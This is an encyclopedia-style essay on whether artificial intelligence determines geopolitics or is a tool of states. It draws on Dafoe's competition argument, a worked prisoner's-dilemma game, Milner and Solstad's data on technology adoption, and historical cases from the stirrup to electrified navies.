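# Whether artificial intelligence determines geopolitics or remains a tool, and whether it threatens global peace and security

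## The claim that AI is more than a tool of states

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a family of computing technologies that do work that otherwise requires human perception, reasoning, planning or language. Since about 2017, heads of government, diplomats, company executives and scholars have disagreed about how it affects relations between states. Some hold that AI is more than a tool. They argue that it changes what states can do and leaves them little choice about whether to do it, and so helps determine which states rise or fall and whether they stay at peace. Others answer that AI is a tool like those before it, because governments and companies decide how to use it and it mostly adds to power they already have.

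### Background

Geopolitics is the competition between states for power and the material conditions that shape it, such as territory, energy and industry. Technology is one of those conditions, because a state that can make steel or enrich uranium has options that states without that ability lack.

Power is a state's ability to get what it wants from others, or to resist them. The historian E. H. Carr wrote in 1939 that power over opinion matters to politics no less than military and economic power. Stéphane Baele, a political scientist at UCLouvain, applies this to AI in a scholars' forum subtitled "Much Ado About Nothing?", which opens with Baele and Bukhari's *Charting AI IR*. AI affects all three kinds of power because it guides weapons, raises productivity, and produces convincing text, images and voices for propaganda.

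Compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, comes from advanced chips in large data centres, so it depends on factories, electricity and money. *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, describes AI as a "constellation of technologies" that also depends on talent, data, algorithms, applications and the work of fitting them together. But chips are physical goods that a government can stop at a border, and the United States has restricted the sale of the most advanced ones to China.

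Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. *The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) reports that by 2023 the best of them used about five billion times as much computing power as the best models of a decade earlier. In spring 2026 the US company Anthropic restricted access to a frontier model called Mythos. According to the Atlantic Council's *Mythos, not the Iran war, is the most significant geopolitical warning*, Mythos could, on its own, find and exploit thousands of previously unknown software flaws in systems that support finance, communications and critical infrastructure.

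Engineers use "AI agent" to mean a system that carries out tasks of many steps with little human direction. The historian Yuval Noah Harari used "agent" in a stronger sense at Davos in January 2026, in a conversation that Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* summarises: "AI is not just another tool. It is an agent." For Harari, an agent learns, changes and makes decisions by itself. Much of the dispute depends on whether agents in the engineers' sense are also agents in Harari's.

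Governments already use AI on a large scale. By September 2026, up to two million people a week were using the US defence department's AI platform, an official said in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*; before the platform opened, about 80,000 people across the department had ever used AI. AI is also speeding up research, including research on AI, and some experts think that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people, could arrive in 2027 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) contrasts that phrase's original meaning with President Donald Trump's use of it as a new label for all artificial intelligence. An American official who uses the term may therefore be referring to a chatbot.

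### How the claim took shape

The best-known statement came from Russian President Vladimir Putin, who told schoolchildren in Yaroslavl on 1 September 2017 that AI was the future of all humankind. He added: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world" (state-funded broadcaster RT, quoted in Meyer, 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). Most accounts left out his next remarks, that such a monopoly would be undesirable and that Russia, if it led, would share its technology as it does with nuclear technology (Levine, 2017, *Russia, AI, and the future of war*).

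Three days later Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, posted that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war, as quoted in The Moscow Times' *After Putin's AI Comments, Elon Musk Imagines World War III* (2017). Later that month Putin toured Yandex, a Russian technology company, and asked its head when AI would "eat us". The executive answered "I hope never" and, according to Big Think's *Putin Weighs in on Artificial Intelligence and Elon Musk Is Alarmed*, pitched AI as just another tool. The main positions were thus all stated within one month of 2017, though nobody had yet argued for any of them at length.

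Putin's claim is that AI matters more than any other technology, so leadership in it determines a country's rank. This is compatible with the view that AI is an instrument, since a nineteenth-century admiral could have said the same of battleships.

The US Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to advise it and the president. NSCAI's *The Final Report*, published in 2021, predicted that AI technologies would be "the most powerful tools in generations" and a source of enormous power for the countries that harness them. It also said that states would use AI to pursue their strategic ambitions. The report describes AI as a tool throughout and still concludes that the United States must win, which shows that one can think AI supremely important without thinking that it escapes its users' control.

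By April 2022, the claim was being made about the present. The Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, announced an op-ed for the technology site TechCrunch by Kane and Wallach (2022), *Artificial intelligence is already upending geopolitics*, and described it as an analysis of how AI is already disrupting geopolitics. Angela Kane is a former under-secretary-general of the United Nations, and Wendell Wallach was a fellow of the council.

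In August 2023, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then led the AI company Inflection, published the fullest argument of this period. They denied that AI is "just another tool or weapon". They argued that AI improves faster than governments can write rules, and that anyone can copy a trained model cheaply, whereas a nuclear weapon is hard to build and hard to hide. Nearly all AI also has both civilian and military uses, since a system that drives cars can drive tanks, and private companies build it. They conceded that earlier technologies had some of these features, but said none had combined them all. They concluded that AI threatens the position of states as the main actors in world politics, and that technology companies should join summits and sign agreements alongside governments. Suleyman's position at Inflection is a reason to examine that last recommendation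 closely, but it does not affect the observations behind it.

Their article contains two accounts of how AI might develop in ways nobody intends. In the first, the cause is rivalry. Washington and Beijing each fear the other's lead more than they fear the technology, so each regards a pause as unilateral disarmament. In the second, companies take decisions that governments cannot follow. The first account fits what happened later. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital intelligence officer, rejected the idea in almost the same words, saying "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", as MeriTalk reported. His response is good evidence that officials feel compelled to race, but weaker evidence that they actually are, because an official who prefers to race has every reason to describe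 the preference as a necessity.

RAND, an American research institute that advises government, published a third account, *AI and Geopolitics*, in November 2023. After discussing scenarios with technologists, policymakers and scholars, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) concluded that AI "could become an actor, not just a factor", with motives unlike those of governments or firms. Yet they sorted their four scenarios by which human organisation controls AI development: American companies, the US government, Chinese institutions, or an international consortium. They raised the possibility of AI as an actor separately, and none of the scenarios tested it.

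Schmidt returned to the subject in *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie, 2024), an essay written with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive. *Foreign Affairs* published it a year after Kissinger's death. Its claim that AI "will become a key determinant of order in the world" is the strongest wording in this history, but the argument behind it is more conditional. Kissinger and colleagues expected countries to keep a degree of stability based on shared norms as long as the major actors were human and AI only advised them. The balance of power would give way to an "uncharted disequilibrium" only if AI became a practically independent political and military force. They also warned of severe asymmetry if some states adopted AI much more readily than others.

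They illustrated the danger of refusing a new technology with the fall of Constantinople. In 1452 a Hungarian engineer offered Emperor Constantine XI a giant cannon. The emperor turned it down, the engineer sold an improved design to the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II, and the sultan's army breached the city's ancient walls in 55 days. The story shows how a ruler can suffer for declining a technology, whatever that ruler wants. It also supports the opposing view, that technology is a tool of states, because by the essay's own account Constantine lacked the material means to buy the cannon, and it went to the richer power.

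By 2026 officials and companies were routinely making this claim. *AI and International Security*, published in February by Pruet, Makanju and two colleagues at OpenAI (2026), opens by saying that AI will reshape the balance of power among nations. In September a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down, and he replied with a shorter version of Putin's sentence, "Whoever wins AI wins". Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* recounts the exchange from news reports. *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?* (The Steady State and Cash, 2026) says the president and technology executives have also begun to talk less about a tool that people use and more about an emerging intelligence that may stand above them.

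### The reply that AI is layered on existing power

RAND has also published the case against, in *For Geopolitics, What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important as What* (2025). The commentary separates AI's indirect effects, through growth, employment and social stability, from direct ones, such as weapons and advice to leaders. It argues that both kinds depend on vast infrastructure, investment and skilled people, most of which the existing great powers already have. The AI race is therefore "layered atop, rather than distinct from, existing power structures", and few smaller states are likely to join the leading powers. The commentary allows for exceptions such as Taiwan, which matters because it makes semiconductors, and armed groups, which could gain a great deal from malicious code or help with biological weapons.

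Later events have weakened part of this case. In April 2025 it seemed reasonable to write that human-level AI might be decades away. A year later Mythos was breaking into software by itself, and by November 2026 experts were discussing the possibility of superintelligence within a year. The structural part of the case does not depend on how capable the systems are. If anything, more capable models that need more chips and money would strengthen it.

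"Much Ado About Nothing?", a scholarly forum, reached a similar view. After reviewing research on war, law and strategy, Baele and Bukhari found that AI appears to accentuate existing gaps and rivalries "rather than shaking down the existing system", though they named the nuclear balance as an area where AI could do more than reinforce them. In their contribution, Christopher Whyte, Scott Cuomo and Benjamin Jensen went further, arguing that the things most likely to produce geopolitical change are "sociological and institutional, not technological". Their precedent is cyber conflict, where early theory went wrong because it focused on the technology and left out the people involved. Early strategists assumed that attackers on the internet would stay anonymous and that anonymity would encourage attacks. Later research found that investigators can often identify the attacker, and that states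 weigh exposure along with many other political risks.

Valerie Sticher takes a middle position in *War and peace in the age of AI*, arguing that the debate over whether AI is a revolution or hype distracts from a subtler but profound transformation that has already begun.

### Three theses

The statement that AI is more than a tool usually bundles three claims together:

- **Determination:** AI shapes outcomes between states whatever its users intend. This is a cousin of technological determinism, the family of views on which technology shapes society more than society shapes technology.
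- **Novelty:** AI does this in a way that earlier technologies did not, for instance because it can be copied like software or can make decisions.
- **Danger:** this effect of AI endangers peace. Whether it also amounts to a "threat to the peace", a finding that only the UN Security Council can make, is a separate legal matter.

Taken in that order, each thesis leads to the next, and Bremmer and Suleyman argue roughly this way. But the theses no longer follow from one another if the novelty thesis means only that AI differs in kind from earlier technologies, and the danger thesis means only that AI makes war more likely.

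It is possible to believe that AI determines geopolitics without believing that it threatens peace. The Atlantic Council commentary likens AI to the Second Industrial Revolution, which moved power from landed aristocracies to industrialists and from empires to nation-states. No government chose that result. If the comparison holds, AI determines geopolitics as earlier technologies did. The commentary predicts greater perils this time because the change is faster, but a reader could accept the comparison and still expect a shift in wealth to which states adjust without fighting.

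The novelty of AI does not by itself imply that it determines outcomes or is dangerous. Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen grant that AI differs from past information technologies in how far the general public can access and manipulate its architecture, but they still hold that institutions decide its effects. Kissinger and colleagues hoped that AI might find settlements that human negotiators miss, which no earlier machine could do. *The Path to AI Arms Control*, which Kissinger wrote earlier with Allison, is grimmer about how the same technology will be used, calling it "in some ways even more terrifying" than nuclear weapons.

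Finally, AI could threaten peace without determining geopolitics or being more than a tool. In Musk's 2017 prediction, the cause of war is competition between governments, who could also compete over a sufficiently valuable oilfield. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* likewise bases its warning to American and Chinese leaders on a reading of history, so the risk need not come from anything unprecedented. RAND's commentator described an army that acquires autonomous weapons, becomes overconfident, overextends itself and loses, even though every weapon may obey its orders. The commentary ends by suggesting that AI's greatest effect may prove to be people's belief in its transformative power. If that is right, AI could help to start a war while remaining an ordinary tool.

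Many AI researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to cause an upheaval but not a disaster. In the survey of 480 researchers, cited by Baele and Bukhari, 73% agreed that automation by AI was likely to bring change on at least the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Only somewhat more than a third found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war.

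## What makes a technology a determinant

People argued that mills, railways and weapons were determinants long before anyone argued it about AI. The debate over those older technologies provides the terms for the debate over AI and a way to test the claim.

### Instrumentalism, determinism and constructivism

Instrumentalism is the view that a technology is a neutral tool, so its users' aims explain its effects. The strategist Colin Gray applied this view to weapons: "Policy makes war, not types of weapons". In the Massachusetts Institute of Technology course *Emerging Technology + International Security*, Lin-Greenberg quotes Gray to counter the idea that offensive weapons cause wars by themselves.

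Technological determinism, in its full form, combines two claims: that technology develops by its own internal logic, and that it then moulds society to fit. Winner, in *Do Artifacts have Politics?*, calls the version that leaves out every other influence "naive technological determinism". Someone could accept one of the two claims without the other, believing, for instance, that steam engines had to come after windmills but that each society used steam as it pleased.

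Social constructivism is the view that social processes decide which devices people build, what form they take and what they are for. Early bicycle makers had competing ideas of what a bicycle was, and its present form was not inevitable. Constructivists and instrumentalists both hold that people control technology, but instrumentalists take the device as finished and look at its user, while constructivists also look at the interests that shaped its design.

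Winner sees "an obvious wisdom" in attending to the social system around a technology, but argues that devices can have political qualities of their own. His best-known example is a set of low bridges on Long Island, which the planner Robert Moses allegedly built so that buses, and therefore poor and Black New Yorkers, could not reach the beaches. Historians dispute whether Moses intended this. If he did, the bridges continued to serve his aim after he left office, whatever later officials wanted. A technology can thus constrain its present users in ways its earlier designers intended.

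Most historians of technology lean towards constructivism. *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994) collects thirteen essays on how far, and by what means, technology determines a society's political and economic forms. According to the publisher's summary, historians who study the origins of technologies closely generally find that technologies are social products and that democracies can control them.

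Heilbroner's *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the classic modern essay on determinism, starts from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists. Heilbroner asked whether technologies arrive in a fixed order and whether each one imposes a particular kind of society.

Heilbroner thought it plausible, though not proven, that technologies develop in a set order. Different inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, most advances are small steps, and scientists can roughly predict what will be possible decades ahead. The deeper reason is that people can build only what their knowledge and workshops allow. Hero of Alexandria made a steam-powered toy in antiquity, but industry could not run on steam until metalworkers could fit a piston precisely to a cylinder, which James Watt and Matthew Boulton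 still struggled to do many centuries later.

Heilbroner gave a more qualified answer about technology's effect on society. A steam-powered factory needs workers who come to one place and keep the machinery's hours, and managers to coordinate them, but the technology does not determine who owns the factory. The Soviet Union called itself socialist and had much the same machinery as older capitalist economies, so Heilbroner thought Marx would have been closer to the truth had he written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager rather than the industrial capitalist.

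Society also acts on technology. Engineers in France and then England introduced interchangeable parts, but the system became established only in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. Heilbroner therefore settled on "soft determinism", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher William James. He also thought determinism was a problem of a particular historical period, in which technical change has accelerated but the means of controlling it are still rudimentary. He was writing about economies and set war aside, but his description fits relations between states well, because no government stands above them to control what they build.

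Strong determinism is the claim that once a technology exists, only one outcome is possible, whatever aims leaders have. Weak determinism is the claim that the technology makes some outcomes much likelier for most of the aims leaders might have. A single counterexample refutes the strong claim, as Soviet factories refute Marx's remark if we read it literally. One counterexample isn't enough to refute the weak claim, so testing it requires comparing many cases. The weak claim can also become trivial, because almost every technology makes something likelier. Anyone who defends it should name the outcome and estimate the size of the effect.

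### Dafoe's argument from competition

According to Lin-Greenberg's course, strict constructivists have to explain how technology differs from any other social phenomenon, while strict determinists fail to explain the mechanism by which technology produces change. The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed such a mechanism, which he called military-economic adaptationism, in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Dafoe now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, which has a commercial interest in people believing that AI development is unavoidable, but he made the argument before he took that job.

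Dafoe restated it in a February 2025 interview with the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. It has five steps:

1. A society can adopt a technology, reject it or change it, and its own ideas and politics decide which.
2. Every way of life needs resources, and other societies want the same resources.
3. When one society uses a technology that makes it richer or stronger, its rivals must copy the technology or risk losing resources to it.
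4. Leaders foresee this and often adopt the technology early, so the pressure works even without a war.
5. Over long periods, the societies that survive and spread are mostly those that took the technologies that bring power, whatever they had preferred at the start.

The fourth step matters because wars between any two given states are rare. Dafoe compares it to a wind tunnel, which lets aircraft designers discard bad wings before anyone flies them. In the same way, a war ministry can discard a policy that would lead to defeat before it is tested in war.

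On this account, people's choices look freer when studied up close than when studied over long periods. A historian reading the minutes of one ministry finds people with different ideas arguing over real options, while a scholar comparing several centuries finds societies converging on similar weapons, factories and administrations. Dafoe thinks both are right about what they study, and compares their disagreement to one about water. Wind and thrown stones explain the ripples on a pond, but a researcher who has studied only ripples would be wrong to dismiss the finding that sea level changes with the position of the moon.

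The historian Alex Roland defends the opposite view in *War and Technology* (2016). As *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) recounts, Roland holds that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Dafoe accepts the metaphor but replies that military and economic competition "forces us through".

Dafoe's fourth step is open to the objection that if leaders respond to threats they only imagine, an ideology of military greatness could explain their behaviour as well as competition does. Dafoe concedes this methodological difficulty, which applies equally to the Pentagon official's remark about "unilateral disarmament". The third step has a different weakness. If "effective" technologies are simply the ones that spread, no evidence could count against the theory, so its defenders must define effectiveness without reference to spread.

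The pressure also varies. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so fear of invasion hardly affects its housing policy. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a great deal, but said warnings about losing ground to an adversary can still change domestic policy in almost any country.

The surviving technologies are not necessarily good for people. Dafoe gives the example of farming, which spread even though it probably lowered the typical person's health and welfare for thousands of years. Dafoe's 2024 article with Morgan MacInnes and Ben Garfinkel, *Anarchy as Architect*, extends the argument to the internal structure of states. It says that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory" (quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025). A technology that seems beneficial could even reduce well-being if it helps unequal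 societies outcompete more equal ones.

### A worked example

A simple game shows how two states can each have full control of its own decision and still produce a result neither wants. Each state decides whether to adopt a new military technology. The first number in each cell is what state A gets, and the second is what state B gets.

| | B refrains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
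| A adopts | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B refrains, A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by refraining. If B adopts, A gets 2 by adopting and 1 by refraining. Adopting is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both adopt and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had refrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody forced either government to adopt, no machine made a decision, and each government will control its own weapon.

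Now suppose other countries impose sanctions that reduce a lone adopter's payoff by 2. Adopting alone then yields 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. If each state expects the other to refrain, neither gains by adopting, so mutual restraint is stable.

But mutual adoption is also stable, because the penalty does not apply when both states adopt, and a state that expects its rival to adopt still prefers 2 to 1. The result now depends on how much each state trusts the other to refrain. If A thinks that B will refrain with probability *p*, A's average payoff is 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* from refraining and 2 from adopting, so A should refrain only if *p* is greater than one half. For a general penalty of *x*, the threshold is 1/*x*, so with a penalty of 4, A should refrain if it thinks B is more than 25% likely to do the same. If inspectors catch a lone adopter with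 probability *d*, the expected penalty falls from 2 to 2*d*, and mutual restraint is stable only when *d* exceeds one half.

Leaders' aims are part of these payoffs, so they can still affect the outcome. New leaders who rank the four results in the same order as the old ones will behave the same way. But if both leaders dislike the weapon so much that adopting it lowers their payoff by 2 in every case, both will refrain. If only one leader dislikes it that much, the other will adopt it, and the reluctant state will get 1 instead of 3. Dafoe's argument implies that such reluctant states tend to change or lose influence.

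### Two centuries of technology adoption

If Dafoe is right, states should adopt technology faster when they compete harder. Milner and Solstad tested this in *Technological Change and the International System* (*World Politics*, 2021). They followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. For each country and technology, they calculated the yearly growth in units per person, such as kilometres of railway, and stopped counting a technology once it became outdated.

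They measured competition by how evenly states share power. For each state, they averaged its shares of the world's total population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy consumption. If *s* is each state's average share and *n* is the number of states, their index of concentration is √[(Σ*s*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)]. The index is 0 when all states have equal shares and 1 when one state has everything.

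In their theory, established firms and landowners often lose from a new technology and press the government to block it. When power is spread evenly, a government is more likely to face a challenge it could lose, so it has more reason to overrule those firms and landowners.

Milner and Solstad's data fit the theory. When concentration is one standard deviation lower, technology use grows by about 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%, a larger effect than they found for war, civil war or the degree of democracy. The effect grew by about 20% when they dropped televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse.

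Sweden's railways show how the threat of war can lead a state to adopt a technology. By 1853 the Swedish parliament had refused to fund railways for more than 25 years, and private attempts to build them had failed. When the Crimean War broke out that October, Swedish politicians began to worry about how a war among great powers would affect them. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications, and parliament soon agreed to pay. Politicians had known about the military uses of railways for years, so a new discovery does not explain the change. In the early 1870s the state spent almost 15% of its revenue on building railways.

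The statistical evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. The main regression has 82,567 observations, but all countries share the same concentration score in any given year, so there are fewer than 200 separate values of concentration. Milner and Solstad partly address this with a second test on 188 yearly averages, where concentration alone accounts for roughly 20% to 50% of the variation, depending on the measure. They also acknowledge that tests of timing cannot establish cause, and that states' power partly consists of the technology they use, though they got similar results after removing steel and energy from the power index.

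Their study supports the part of Dafoe's argument in which competition drives adoption. It does not show that any technology decides which states win, because it examines how the distribution of power affects technology adoption, not the reverse. The main regression explains only about 9% of the variation in adoption across countries, technologies and years, so competition is one pressure among many. If competitive pressure weakens when a few states hold most of the power, technological determinism describes some periods better than others.

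### Testing for a determinant

Both the game and the Swedish case separate what leaders want from what a technology makes possible. Historical cases allow the same separation, at least roughly. If the outcome changes when leaders' aims vary and the technology stays fixed, leaders' choices mattered, as instrumentalists expect. If the outcome changes when the technology varies and the aims stay fixed, the technology was a determinant. A single case can meet both conditions.

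The answer depends on the outcome. Railways may have determined how fast armies moved, but not whether governments sent them. Clean comparisons are also rare, partly because a new technology can change what leaders want. Still, the test adds rigor that the field needs. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, warns that military historians can slip into determinism without saying so, and that soldiers and political leaders often see technology as transformative.

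#### The stirrup and feudalism

In 1962 the historian Lynn White argued that the stirrup helped to create feudal society. A rider with stirrups can strike with the full weight of a charging horse and stay in the saddle. In White's account, the eighth-century Frankish ruler Charles Martel recognised this advantage. Horses and armour were expensive, so Martel took land from the church and gave it to men who would fight on horseback. This exchange of land for mounted service then became the basis of feudal society.

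Other rulers had the same technology and got different results. The Byzantines and the Chinese used stirrups without developing Frankish feudalism. The English also had them but fought on foot at Hastings in 1066. The historians Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton objected in 1963 that White had drawn too much from scanty evidence, and Bernard Bachrach later argued that Martel's armies did not depend on cavalry charges.

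Strong determinism fails here, and White did not hold it. The same book describes technology as an open door. White also thought that the English suffered heavily at Hastings for making so little use of the stirrup, which anticipates Dafoe's argument, but one closely fought battle is poor evidence for that argument.

#### Railway timetables in July 1914

The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Time-Table* (1969) that railway plans helped cause the First World War. Each great power had planned in great detail how to move its army by train, and each feared that a rival would finish mobilizing first. Germany's plan required an attack on France through Belgium even if the quarrel was with Russia.

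On 1 August 1914 a misunderstood message from London led Kaiser Wilhelm II to believe that Britain might keep France out of the war. Wilhelm told Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff, to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. A technology appears to have prevented a head of state from carrying out his aim.

But the obstacle was a plan written by officers. In 1913, the General Staff had stopped updating its alternative plan for a deployment to the east. Hermann von Staabs, a general who had worked on the army's railways, later published a detailed case that the army could have turned east. In Russia, Tsar Nicholas II ordered general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening and approved it again the next day. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has argued that the leaders of 1914 understood what mobilisation meant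 and did not simply lose control of it.

Europe's powers had railways and mobilisation plans during the Moroccan crises of 1905 and 1911 and the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913, yet no general war followed, so railways did not make war certain. They did shorten the time for diplomacy, because armies could not have gathered millions of men within weeks without them, and that speed gave leaders a reason to fear mobilising too late.

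Leaders before 1914 also misjudged the technology. Lin-Greenberg notes that historians generally think defenders had the advantage, while practitioners at the time thought attackers did. That mistake created part of the pressure to move first.

#### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Japanese armies used firearms widely in the civil wars of the late sixteenth century. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, then restricted them. Dafoe says in the 80,000 Hours interview that the government gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan lost the technology. European states kept improving their firearms, so for about two centuries the same technology led to very different outcomes.

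Historians consider part of this story exaggerated. David Howell, among others, has found that villagers kept many guns to protect their crops from animals, and some lords kept arsenals and schools of gunnery. The use of guns in war did decline, partly because the Tokugawa had won and there were no more wars to fight. Japan was also an archipelago and hard to invade, as Wiblin pointed out, so it had choices that a state on the Asian steppe would not have had.

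In July 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships to open Japan to trade. He demonstrated his cannon, left white flags for the Japanese to use if they wanted a bombardment to stop, and promised to come back with more ships. About 15 years of upheaval followed, after which a new government set out to learn Western industry and warfare as fast as it could.

An earlier American visit provides a rough control for this case. In 1846 Commodore James Biddle arrived with two sailing warships to ask for trade, and left when the Japanese refused. The shogunate wanted to keep foreigners out on both occasions. The obvious difference was that Perry had steamships, although he was also far readier to threaten force. An instrumentalist can fairly add that Perry was carrying out American policy and that the ships were his government's tools. They were also a determinant for Japan,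 because a technology that one state uses as a tool can be a determinant for the state that faces it.

#### Nuclear weapons

The American military historian Trevor Dupuy did not believe that technology by itself decides success or failure in battle. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare*, he thought the hydrogen bomb might be the one exception, able to change warfare and the balance of power by itself.

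Leaders with very different aims have controlled nuclear weapons since 1945, including Joseph Stalin, Dwight Eisenhower, Mao Zedong, and the leaders of India and Pakistan. None of them used a nuclear weapon in war after 1945, and no two nuclear-armed states have fought an all-out war. If the weapons determine this outcome, we would expect it to stay the same under such different leaders, as it has. Nuclear-armed states still fought each other on a smaller scale, as in the Soviet-Chinese border clashes of 1969 and the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999, so any effect the weapons have is more on the scale of wars than on whether they occur.

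The other half of the test is harder to apply, because nobody can observe how the Cold War would have gone without nuclear weapons. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that the United States and the Soviet Union would probably have avoided a major war anyway, since both remembered the Second World War and were fairly content with their position. Nina Tannenwald, another political scientist, attributes the non-use of nuclear weapons largely to a taboo that built up over decades. If Tannenwald is right, a social norm explains much of the restraint that others credit to the technology.

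States have had much more choice about acquiring nuclear weapons. Many countries that could have built them have not, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them. Milner and Solstad, citing earlier research, note that the two superpowers cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology, and suggest that this was easier because they held so much of the world's power. The superpowers' cooperation worked much like the penalty in the game, because it meant other states stood to lose by adopting the weapon alone.

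## How AI changes the balance of power between states

A general-purpose technology is one that improves many sectors at once and spreads over decades. Electricity is the standard example, and scholars and policymakers now routinely compare AI with it. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) lists the three characteristics that economists usually require. The technology must keep improving for a long time, have many different kinds of use in many industries, and depend on accompanying inventions and changes for its main benefits. Nearly every industry uses screws, but only to fasten things together, so they fail the second condition. Electric motors meet the third, because factory owners saved little energy by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor and gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor.

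There are two accounts of how a technology like AI shifts power between states. In the first, the state that invents it first gains most, because it dominates a new industry and keeps the profits until rivals catch up. In the second, the state that spreads it through its whole economy gains most, whoever invented it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding defends the second account in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Germany led the new chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power, which Ding attributes to the spread of machine tools across American industry and a broad supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely.

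The balance of power depends on who trains the best AI model if the first account is right, and on how many firms, offices and military units can use a good model effectively if the second is right.

### How electricity changed armies and navies

Ding and Dafoe tested the second account on the electrification of armed forces, mainly from the mid-1800s to the end of the First World War. They predicted that electricity would affect military power through many different uses and, indirectly, by making industry more productive. They expected the largest effects to take decades to appear, and armed forces backed by a strong civilian electrical industry to gain most.

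Militaries used electricity in varied ways. The French used searchlights to expose Prussian besiegers around Paris in 1870–71, and other armies and navies soon adopted them. Electric instruments let one officer aim and fire all of a battleship's heavy guns together, and about half the British battle fleet could do this by 1914. Telegraphs helped coordinate mass armies, and British codebreakers read German messages during the First World War.

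People at the time largely did not foresee this. Popular writers expected electric rays that would destroy whole armies, and the inventor Richard Gatling thought such a machine would bring peace. Even Bradley Fiske, a naval officer who patented electrical devices and did much to electrify the US Navy, said in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

Electricity's effect on industry was at least as important. Electric motors accounted for less than 5% of the mechanical power installed in American factories in 1899 and 55% in 1919. The shift made mass production easier. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and by the war's end its factories were making 30,000 a year. Other industrial changes contributed to that increase, and some economic historians question how much electrification raised productivity.

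Electricity and radio each took decades to put to full use. Engineers had a practical dynamo by 1871, but electricity's full effect on American manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet carried radio by 1900, and the Royal Navy had a patchy worldwide network by 1914. Military aircraft first carried radios in 1916–18, with poor results, and Germany fully equipped its air force only in 1938. Some of the delay came from people rather than equipment. The US Navy took about fifteen years to adopt radio fully because senior officers, used to being masters of their own ships at sea, did not want orders from shore.

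Russia's experience with electricity suggests that military investment in a new technology is not enough without a strong domestic industry. In 1904 Russian forces were the first to jam an enemy's radio in battle. The military also trained scientists, paid for research and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. But Russia had no leading electrical company, and the First World War cut off the foreign parts its industry relied on. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read Russian marching orders sent by radio, and they captured 100,000 men.

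Russia was also poorer than Britain and may have had a less capable military, so Ding and Dafoe examined submarines, a technology that depended less on a broad industrial base. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and the best of them matched foreign ones. The gap with Britain was much smaller in submarines than in electrical equipment, as the theory predicts.

This comparison only modestly supports the second account. It covers one pair of countries, and it compares the Russian navy's submarines with a failure that was mostly the Russian army's, so differences between the two services could explain part of the result. And Germany lost the war despite having one of the strongest electrical industries in the world.

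If AI takes as long as electricity did to have its largest military effects, they might not come until around the 2050s, counting from the advances in deep learning of the early 2010s. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge evidence that each new general-purpose technology raises productivity sooner than the last. The Pentagon's AI platform has two million weekly users, which also suggests that first use now spreads much faster than it did with radio. Reorganising a military around AI may still be slow. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared armed forces that acquire AI but cannot absorb it to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

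### What first movers gain

The political scientist Michael Horowitz had already made a similar comparison in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), arguing that AI is more like the internal combustion engine than a weapon. An engine doesn't win battles by itself, but it powers trucks, tanks and aircraft, and its military value depends on how officers use them.

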